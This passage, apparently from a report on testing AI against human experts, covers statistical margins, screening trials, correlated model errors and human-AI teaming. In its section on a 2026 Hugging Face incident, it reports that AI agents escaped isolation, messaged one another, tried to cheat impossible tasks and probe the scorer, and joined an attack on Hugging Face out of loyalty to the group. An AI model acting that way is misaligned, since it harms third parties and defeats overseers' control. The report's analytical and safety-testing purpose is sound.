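With 100 cases per group, the difference isn't significant, but the machine might be missing almost twice as many cancers as people do. A manufacturer who wanted to find no significant difference could run a small trial. With 10,000 cases per group, the machine is significantly worse than people but still passes, because the shortfall is almost certainly below 3 points.

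A trial can be smaller if the machine and the people read the same cases. Suppose both miss 6% of the cancers, the machine alone misses another 5%, and the people alone miss another 4%. The miss rates are still 11% and 10%, but when both read the same 1,000 cancers, the upper limit falls to about 2.9 points, so the machine passes. A smaller trial helps because cancers are rare in screening. At a rate of 0.7%, it takes about 140,000 mammograms to collect 1,000 of them.

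The hospital also needs a margin for false alarms, because a machine could avoid missing any cancers by flagging everybody. Zeng and colleagues pooled results for one AI product at different settings. At a very sensitive setting, it missed a cancer in 0.02% of examinations but raised a false alarm in 72%. At a much stricter setting, the figures were 0.12% and 11%.

### Justifying the margin

A margin is easier to judge as a number of patients. Three points means accepting up to 30 more missed cancers in every 1,000. The people responsible can then say what patients would get in return, such as a faster result, and ask patients whether the exchange is worth it. (Accepting more misses to save money needs the further conditions discussed earlier.)

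The margin should also be small compared with the benefit of the current service. If radiologists find only 5 percentage points more of the cancers than a cheap alternative does, a 3-point margin could give up more than half of that benefit. Losses can also accumulate if each new machine is allowed to be 3 points worse than the one before. Three replacements could then add 9 points to the miss rate without any machine failing its test. The hospital can prevent this by comparing every new machine with the original human performance.

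Some published margins are wide. *Noninferiority and Equivalence Evaluation of Clinical Performance*, which compared film and digital methods of reading mammograms, allowed a difference of 0.1 in sensitivity. Two methods could therefore count as equivalent even if one found nearly ten more of every 100 cancers. That margin might suit a quick check for serious faults but seems too wide for deciding who reads the scans.

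### The MASAI trial

The largest test described here, the MASAI trial, took place in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

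The MASAI trial tested radiologists working with AI. The software sent mammograms with a lower risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two, and marked suspicious areas. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial is no evidence that the AI could screen women alone. Reading by two radiologists was a good comparator because it is what the women would otherwise have had.

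The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The margin was 20%, so the rate with AI-supported screening could be at most 1.2 times the usual rate. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI-supported group and 1.76 in the usual group. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported screening passed narrowly. At the usual group's rate, the margin would have allowed about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women.

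The trial didn't show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because a ratio of 1 is well inside the confidence interval. But sensitivity was higher with AI support, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites earlier reports from the trial, in which screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

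These are strong results for the combination the researchers tested. The main gap is that, as Sánchez notes, none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have harmed the patient) or deaths from breast cancer. Some of the extra cancers detected may be overdiagnoses.

### Interchangeability

A count of missed cancers requires somebody to know who had cancer. Where the reference answer is unclear, testers can ask instead whether a machine could take one judge's place without increasing disagreement. Obuchowski and colleagues described such a method for medical imaging in *Testing for interchangeability of imaging tests* (2014). *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy* used it to test whether a simplified set of back scans could replace the standard set. Adapted to a machine, the steps are:

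1. Two radiologists read the same patients' scans separately, and the tester records how often they agree.
2. The tester replaces one radiologist's answers with the machine's and records how often the machine agrees with the other radiologist.
3. The tester subtracts the second rate from the first. The result is the individual equivalence index.
4. A computer draws a new sample of patients at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the index. It does this 1,000 times to produce a 95% confidence interval.
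5. The machine passes if the upper end of the interval is below a margin set in advance.

Suppose the radiologists agree with each other on 85% of scans and with the machine on 83%, so the index is 2 points. If the interval runs from 0 to 4 points and the margin is 5, the machine passes. The margin needs a justification here too. *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, a study of children's hip X-rays, set its margin at 3 degrees by consensus among its authors. A better basis would be evidence about how large an error would change a child's treatment.

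*How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* says that the types of disagreement must be similar, as well as the rates. If radiologists disagree with each other about whether a tumour is small or medium, but the machine and a radiologist disagree about whether there is a tumour, the machine can't take a radiologist's place, even if the two rates are equal.

Like other scores based on expert opinion, this test can penalise a machine for being right. Suppose each radiologist is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no cases. If their errors are unrelated, they agree with each other 82% of the time and with a perfect machine 90% of the time, so the machine passes. If they are all wrong on the same 10%, they always agree with each other but agree with the perfect machine only 90% of the time, so the machine fails.

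For measurements, such as how much blood the heart pumps with each beat, testers can compare squared differences. *A formal validation of a deep learning-based automated workflow*, which tested AI readings of heart ultrasound scans against three human experts, used the formula

(D_MH − D_HH) / (D_HH / 2),

where D_MH is the average squared difference between the machine and a person, and D_HH is the average between two people. Zero means that the machine differs from people as much as they differ from each other. If D_MH is 45 and D_HH is 36, the result is 9 / 18 = 0.5. Provided that everybody's errors are random and unrelated, this means that the machine's errors have 50% more variance than a person's.

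This test is easier to pass when the people the machine is compared with are less consistent, so the choice of people matters again. *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* took its human measurements from routine clinical reports and specialist laboratory reports. The test might have been harder for the AI to pass if it had used only the specialist reports.

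### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a similar test for large language models that label or grade material, work that researchers would otherwise give to people called annotators. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 cases:

1. Leave out one person. For each case, calculate how well that person's answer agrees with the remaining people's, and how well the machine's does.
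2. Count the cases in which the machine agrees at least as well as the person, and those in which the person agrees at least as well as the machine. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the machine's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper and faster the machine is.
4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests.
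5. The machine passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose doctors A and C and the machine call a mole malignant, and doctor B calls it benign. With B left out, the machine agrees with both remaining doctors and B agrees with neither, so the machine does better than B. With A or C left out, the machine and the left-out doctor each agree with one of the remaining two, so they tie.

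The result can depend heavily on ε. Suppose that, over 100 cases, the machine does better than A on 10, A does better on 15, and they tie on 75. The machine then does at least as well as A in 85% of cases, and A does at least as well as the machine in 90%. The 5-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points. The machine wins comfortably if ε is 0.2, but it doesn't win if ε is 0.1. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

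Calderon and colleagues suggest setting ε, the allowance given to the machine, at 0.2 when it replaces experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost the most. This may be reasonable for labelling research data. In diagnosis, these values would give the machine the largest allowance when it replaces the most reliable people. They accept other values if researchers can justify them, for example by the consequences of mistakes. A hospital should probably choose a much smaller ε.

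Researchers tested six language models, now outdated, on ten sets of data. On nine of the sets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results varied even within a task. When the models scored photographs of skin lesions, they passed on features such as the number of colours but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A hospital should therefore test each part of the job separately.

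Showing that a machine is as good as one doctor doesn't justify replacing a whole panel with it. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time. A machine as good as one of them could take one doctor's place without lowering that figure, provided its errors were also unrelated to theirs. If it replaced all three, accuracy would fall to 80%.

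Calderon and colleagues' test requires the same people to judge all the cases, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its method repeatedly draws three human answers for each case, replaces one with the machine's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a margin. By default, the margin is 10% of human disagreement. If human agreement is 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.4 and the margin is 0.04.

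The researchers tried 18 more recent models on 20 sets of data. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with the standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. One set of images also had known right answers, so they could check the test itself. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

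A machine that answers at random can pass when people barely agree, because the margin grows with human disagreement. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. A machine can also pass by matching the majority's answers but not those of a smaller group with different views. If that group's views matter, the tester can run the test separately within each group, as long as every case has at least three answers from each group.

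## Checking for rare, severe and shared errors

A machine can pass a non-inferiority test and still be more dangerous than the people it replaces. Its mistakes may do more harm than theirs or fall mostly on one group of patients. It may also fail on the same cases as whoever checks its work. An error rate measures none of this, and the worst mistakes are so rare that an ordinary test may not include any.

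### Counting harm as well as errors

Suppose two readers each judge 1,000 scans and get 50 wrong (the figures are invented). Before the test, the people responsible agreed on how much harm to assign to each kind of error: 1 unit for a minor error, such as a needless repeat scan, 10 for one that leads to avoidable surgery, and 100 for one that leads to death or permanent disability. Each reader's total harm is the sum of the units for all 50 errors.

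| | Minor errors | Serious errors | Catastrophic errors | Error rate | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 45 | 5 | 0 | 5% | 95 |
| Reader B | 40 | 5 | 5 | 5% | 590 |

Reader B does about six times as much harm as Reader A with the same error rate. The weights are debatable, but which reader does more harm doesn't depend much on them. If a catastrophic error counted as 20 units instead of 100, B's total would be 190, still twice A's.

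B's total is much less certain than its error rate, because 500 of the 590 units come from just five errors. With so few, B's true average could plausibly be between about two and 12 catastrophic errors per 1,000 scans, which would put the total between about 250 and 1,260. A weighted total can also be the same for many small errors as for a few large ones. A machine that made none of B's five catastrophic errors but ordered 500 more needless scans would get the same score as B. The hospital should therefore report catastrophic errors separately and set a separate limit for them.

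### The patients the machine serves worst

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, recommend measuring accuracy separately for each sub-population and comparing a system's test data with data from the place where it will work. They also ask whether a system's unacceptable answers follow a persistent pattern, because two equally accurate systems can differ in this.

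In an invented example, a machine misses 200 of 10,000 tumours, or 2%. It misses 95 of the 9,500 tumours in patients scanned on new equipment (1%) and 105 of the 500 in patients scanned on an old model (21%). At a hospital that owns only the old model, the machine would miss 21% of tumours. The tester should report the worst result as well as the average, both for groups of people and for conditions such as the equipment, the time of day or the weather.

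Some groups will look badly served purely by chance. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of missing any tumour, whatever the group, and the tester examines 20 groups with 50 tumours each. There is about a 70% chance that at least one group will show a miss rate of 18% or more. The tester should choose the groups in advance and check the worst group again on new cases.

Results from small groups can also look too good. If a machine misses none of 30 tumours in children, its true miss rate for children could still be about 10%.

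### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare failure

That 10% comes from the rule of three. If a machine fails in a share p of cases and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the highest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

If no failures occur in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that a failure happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the tester therefore needs about 30,000 cases without one.

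Machines that are safer than the target often fail this test. One that fails in 1 of every 20,000 cases is twice as safe as the target but has only about a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. After one failure, the tester needs about 47,000 cases in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

The rule also assumes that somebody would notice every failure. If the checks catch only half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

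### Deaths and driverless cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for RAND, a US research organisation. They took the US rate of about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise needs about 96 deaths.

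Injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates sooner. In a peer-reviewed paper in Traffic Injury Prevention, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless taxi company Waymo, compared the crash rate of its cars with that of human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Over 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, up to January 2025, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. Injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

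This is strong evidence about injuries on the roads where those cars drove, although the company's own staff produced it. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so it suits a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but a passenger who would otherwise take a taxi with a sober professional driver needs a different comparison. Minor crashes are also harder to compare than serious ones, because people don't report all of them to the police.

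The comparison can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would be expected to have only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. Even with no deaths on record, the upper limit on the cars' death rate would be 5.3 per 100 million miles, nearly five times the human rate. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes fast rural roads. Fewer serious injuries make fewer deaths likely but not certain, because the crashes that a machine fails to avoid could be unusually severe.

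### When two readers miss the same case

A hospital can guard against a rare mistake by having a second reader check the first. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same cases. Let q be each reader's miss rate and r the correlation of their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the readers always miss the same cases. Then

P(both miss) = q² + r·q(1 − q).

The first term is the chance that both miss a case by coincidence. The second is what the correlation adds. If each reader misses 10% of tumours, the results are:

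| Correlation r | Both miss | Per 1,000 tumours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent readers) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 (identical copies) | 10% | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the number of tumours that both readers miss.

Two readers' errors can be correlated even if the readers share nothing but the cases. Suppose 20% of tumours are hard to see, and each reader misses 42% of those but only 2% of the rest, for an overall miss rate of 10%. If their misses are otherwise unrelated, both readers will miss 0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02² ≈ 3.6% of tumours, rather than the 1% a hospital would expect if it assumed independence. The correlation between their misses is 0.28.

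### How often language models make the same mistakes

Buying the second reader from a different company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

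Random picking is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options tempt everyone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote didn't always select it.

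Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula for two readers gives a similar result. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, two judges are both wrong 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.64% if they were independent.

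A weaker model can be a useful check on a stronger one. The six leading models in the study averaged 89% accuracy and five smaller open-weight models averaged 66%, but the correlation between a leading model's errors and a smaller one's was only 0.07. Extended to unequal error rates, the formula gives about 4.8% of cases in which a leading model and a smaller one would both be wrong, compared with about 5.3% for two leading models from different companies, whose errors had a correlation of 0.42. But the leading model and the smaller one would disagree on about 35% of cases, compared with 11% for two leading models, and somebody would have to settle each disagreement.

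Correlation also limits what a larger panel can add. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the reference answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independence would predict fewer than one, and 9.1% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong.

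Many of Kohli's questions had divided the 100 people, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. But on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as the models. That estimate is rough because it treats everyone as interchangeable and because the same people supplied the reference answers.

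### Whether better models share more errors

Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among more accurate models, as did Hossain and colleagues. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated financial markets, where two capable models from different companies were more alike than two weak models from one company. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the errors of its two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of eight weaker models averaged 0.90. That study used just 62 tasks and measured how far each answer drifted, not whether it was wrong, which might explain some of the difference.

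Part of the dispute is about what counts as excess correlation. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) When they allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and adjusting for difficulty hides the blind spot. They conclude that the amount of excess correlation depends on the analyst's assumptions and choice of models and questions.

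A hospital choosing a second reader needs to know how many cases both readers miss, measured on its own kind of work. It doesn't need to know whether they missed a tumour because it was hard to see or because they had similar training, since the result for the patient is the same. The cause matters when the hospital tries to lower that count, because a new reader with different training won't help if the image doesn't show the tumour.

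For forecasts, even the plain correlation can mislead. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions about future events. An error here is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads on every toss, their errors will be perfectly correlated, although neither has misjudged the coin. Some of the 0.77 is therefore due to chance, and the paper doesn't separate that part from shared misjudgement.

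Asking the same language model again, or asking another copy of it, is a weak check, even though its answers vary from one attempt to the next. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and the correlation was 0.91 between two attempts by the same model and 0.59 between different models.

AI-written programs can share faults too. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running 23 models, write 48 versions of one program. They found that the versions often failed together. A company that runs several AI-written versions as backups for one another may get less protection than it expects.

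### The Hugging Face incident

Copies can also fail together because one influences another. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) on cybersecurity problems. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days to investigate. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the main outside account.

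OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. That is 58% of the agents in contact, but well under 10% of all the agents launched. The 58% isn't a failure rate for OpenAI's agents in general, because many of the 1,200 had started looking for a way to cheat after OpenAI unintentionally gave them impossible tasks.

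The formula for two readers describes copies that fail separately on the same case. Here the agents also passed their discoveries to one another, so hundreds of them quickly copied what had worked for one. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. In their written reasoning, the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but gave helping the group as a reason to take part. Testing one agent alone could not have shown how the group would behave.

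In their reasoning, the agents also shared the mistaken assumption that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, but METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how that scorer worked.

The evidence has limits. METR's data was missing a small part of the activity, and the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the data. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the evaluation, so it may have had some of the same blind spots as the agents whose records it read. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that an internal research model was the main driver of the incident and that the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on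 its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. The incident therefore doesn't show how often agents with those safeguards would do the same.

A tester can't count copies of a machine as independent cases, because their failures may be correlated. The formula for panels of judges gives a rough correction. Suppose a machine makes no serious errors on 30,000 scans, 100 from each of 300 hospitals, and failures within a hospital have a correlation of 0.05. The scans then count as about 30,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 5,000 independent ones. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the serious error rate at 6 in 10,000, rather than the 1 in 10,000 it would give for 30,000 independent scans. For agents that can message one another, the correlation could be far higher, and the tester may have to treat the whole group as one case.

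### Testing for situations that a sample would miss

No sample can include every situation a machine will meet. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that when testers can't see how a system's software works, they don't know how it will perform in scenarios they haven't tried. Its recommended methods include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail, and automated searches for unusual cases and for the boundary between success and failure.

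Larwood and colleagues ask questions about a system that can help testers decide where to search for errors. One is whether a small change in the input produces a large change in the answer. A tester could take a scan that the machine reads correctly and darken it or add noise in small steps until the answer changes. Another question is whether performance falls gradually or suddenly near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for.

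A targeted search can prove that a failure exists, but it can't give the failure rate, because the tester chose the cases for being difficult. To estimate the rate, the tester also needs to know how often each situation occurs. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in heavy rain on one trip in 100,000, and a car fails in 50 of 1,000 simulated versions of this. The estimated failure rate from this situation is

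(1 / 100,000) × (50 / 1,000) = 1 in 2 million trips.

Testing on real roads would take about 6 million trips without such a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 2 million. Simulation is much faster and harms nobody, but its estimate depends on the inputs. The estimate will be too low if the situation is ten times as common as assumed, or if the simulated road gives too much grip. Testers can check the grip by repeating a sample of the simulated cases on a test track, but they can't calculate the risk from a situation that nobody thought to simulate.

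Near misses are more common than disasters, so they give some warning of such situations. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. METR's account adds that agents were already leaving one another messages in June. Counting unauthorised messages would have harmed nobody and could have started weeks before the attack. Aviation's duty to report safety occurrences is useful for the same reason.

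The hospital can keep the machine away from cases it hasn't been tested on. Larwood and colleagues suggest warning the operator when a system approaches the edge of the conditions it was designed for, or designing it for a wider range of conditions than it is expected to meet. They caution that a system may not detect that it has reached the edge, and that researchers still don't know how to confirm that these limits are correct. The Department of Defense also recommends runtime assurance, which usually means a separate monitor that steps in when the main system behaves unsafely. The monitor needs different weaknesses from the main system, because if both rely on the same faulty sensor, they will miss the same danger.

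The restrictions also need testing, since isolation was supposed to contain OpenAI's agents. A restriction that depends on a simple fact is easier to enforce. If a machine has read scans of only 30 children with tumours, and missed none, the hospital can exclude children by date of birth. If the hospital has decided that a miss rate of 1% is acceptable, it could lift the restriction after 300 such scans without a miss, when the upper limit on the miss rate falls to 1%.

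## Testing the machine and its operator together

Most AI tools in hospitals give their answer to a doctor, who can follow or override it. Patients depend on how well the doctor and machine perform together, which neither the machine's score nor the doctor's predicts. The doctor needs to know when to accept an answer that may be wrong, and the hospital needs to find out whether its doctors judge this correctly.

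### Reliance and stated trust

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, perhaps because she has no time to switch it on. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't show whether she relies on the machine too much or too little.

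Reliance is appropriate when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See describe cases of too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

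For a machine that gives separate answers, a tester can count both failures:

- the share of the machine's wrong answers that the operator follows
- the share of its right answers that the operator overrides.

On an uncertain task, every operator will sometimes follow a wrong answer from the machine or override a right one. An operator who follows every answer never overrides a right one but catches no errors, and one who overrides every answer catches all the errors but also rejects every right answer.

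### When overriding helps

Suppose a machine answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 88 right. The operator overrides it on 15 of them. The machine was right on nine of those and the operator on six. (The figures are invented.)

| | Operator follows | Operator overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 79 | 9 | 88 |
| Machine wrong | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The pair gets 88 − 9 + 6 = 85 right, three fewer than the machine alone. The operator doesn't look careless, since she caught half of the machine's errors and overrode only about 10% of its right answers. But the machine had far more right answers than errors, so she still spoiled more answers than she fixed.

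Write a for the machine's accuracy, c for the share of its wrong answers that the operator corrects, and u for the share of its right answers that she overrides. On yes-or-no questions,

joint accuracy = a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c.

This is higher than a only when c/u is greater than a/(1 − a). With a machine that is right 88% of the time, the operator has to be more than 88/12 ≈ 7.3 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. In the example she was only 4.9 times as likely. If the machine improved to 98%, she would have to be more than 49 times as likely, so an operator who raises accuracy with a mediocre machine may lower it once the machine improves.

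Overriding the machine helps only if the operator is right more often than the machine on the cases she overrides. When there are more than two possible answers, it isn't enough for the machine to be wrong on most of those cases, because the operator can replace one wrong answer with another. If she overrides 15 cases, and the machine was right on six, she was right on five and neither was right on four, then the machine was wrong on nine of the 15, but overriding it still reduced the number of right answers from six to five.

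An operator who disagrees with the machine needs a further reason to override it. Suppose she would get 80% of the yes-or-no questions right alone, and her errors are unrelated to the machine's. They will disagree on about 27% of cases, and the machine will be right in 65% of those disagreements. She should accept its answer unless something about the case makes the machine more likely wrong than right. The best reason to override it is usually information the machine lacks, such as a patient's history.

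That rule treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose a missed illness does nine units of harm and a false alarm does one. If the six answers she corrected were missed illnesses, and the nine she wrongly changed were for healthy patients she then admitted, she prevented 54 units of harm and caused nine. The pair would then be less accurate than the machine alone but safer.

Fifteen overrides are also too few to judge an operator by. An operator with a 50% chance of being right on each override would get six or fewer of 15 right about 30% of the time. At the rates in the example, the loss would become statistically significant only after roughly 100 overrides, which would take more than 600 cases.

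### Whether the pair beats the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The second comparison is slightly unfair to the pair, because the better performer was chosen after the results were known, so its score partly reflects luck.

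The average conceals a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from a single experiment, with equally accurate AI, illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

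Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves. This is consistent with what overriding a machine requires, since people who can barely recognise a fake review have little chance of recognising when the machine has misjudged one.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. Reassuringly,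 the pattern matches the earlier review, which people compiled by hand.

Pairs of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways. The MASAI trial, which combined radiologists and AI successfully, also divided some of the work by having the software determine how many radiologists read each mammogram.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines why a person and an AI can fail as a pair. In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of chest diseases from X-rays, with or without an AI's estimates and with or without the patient's clinical history. Accuracy was measured against the average opinion of five chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its estimates moved theirs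 about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average their accuracy did not improve. It did improve when they saw the clinical history, which the AI never had.

The average did not change because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's estimates helped when they put the probability of a disease very low and did harm when they fell in the uncertain middle range. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes by radiologists, who gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own and treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

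In an invented example, a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. On its own, the AI's result would multiply the odds by 6. But most of that result comes from the same shadow, so it should multiply her odds by only 1.5, which gives 27%. If she treats the result as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 6 and reaches 60%. If she also gives it only half the weight she should, she multiplies them by √6 ≈ 2.4 and reaches 38%. The second mistake partly offsets the first, but she still overestimates the risk.

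A calculation that combined both sources correctly would have had a ranking score of 0.88, against 0.85 for the AI. But given how radiologists actually used the AI, the researchers calculate that it would be best to leave most cases to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. The AI was an academic model that used only the X-ray, so a newer one might lead to a different division of cases.

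A person and a machine can do better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a stock-ordering algorithm advised a language model, which then advised a person. The person's final decisions scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, the person using only the algorithm and the language model using the algorithm without the person. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from only three versions of one task.

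### Displaying the machine's uncertainty

If operators could see which answers were doubtful, they could save their overrides for those. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this by keeping an AI's accuracy at 66% and varying how well its stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. When the separation was better, people working with the AI more often outperformed both the AI alone and their own unaided work. An increase of 0.1 in the ranking score, which measures this separation, went with a gain of about 2 percentage points over the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

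The same idea can backfire if the machine expresses doubt about the wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used recordings of a puzzle in which a person told an AI which pieces to place but couldn't see the AI's board. They showed the exchanges to 210 people, who decided whether to accept each move. Different groups saw different messages from the AI.

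| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, plus hedges where the AI's own estimate was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board itself | 65% | 30% |

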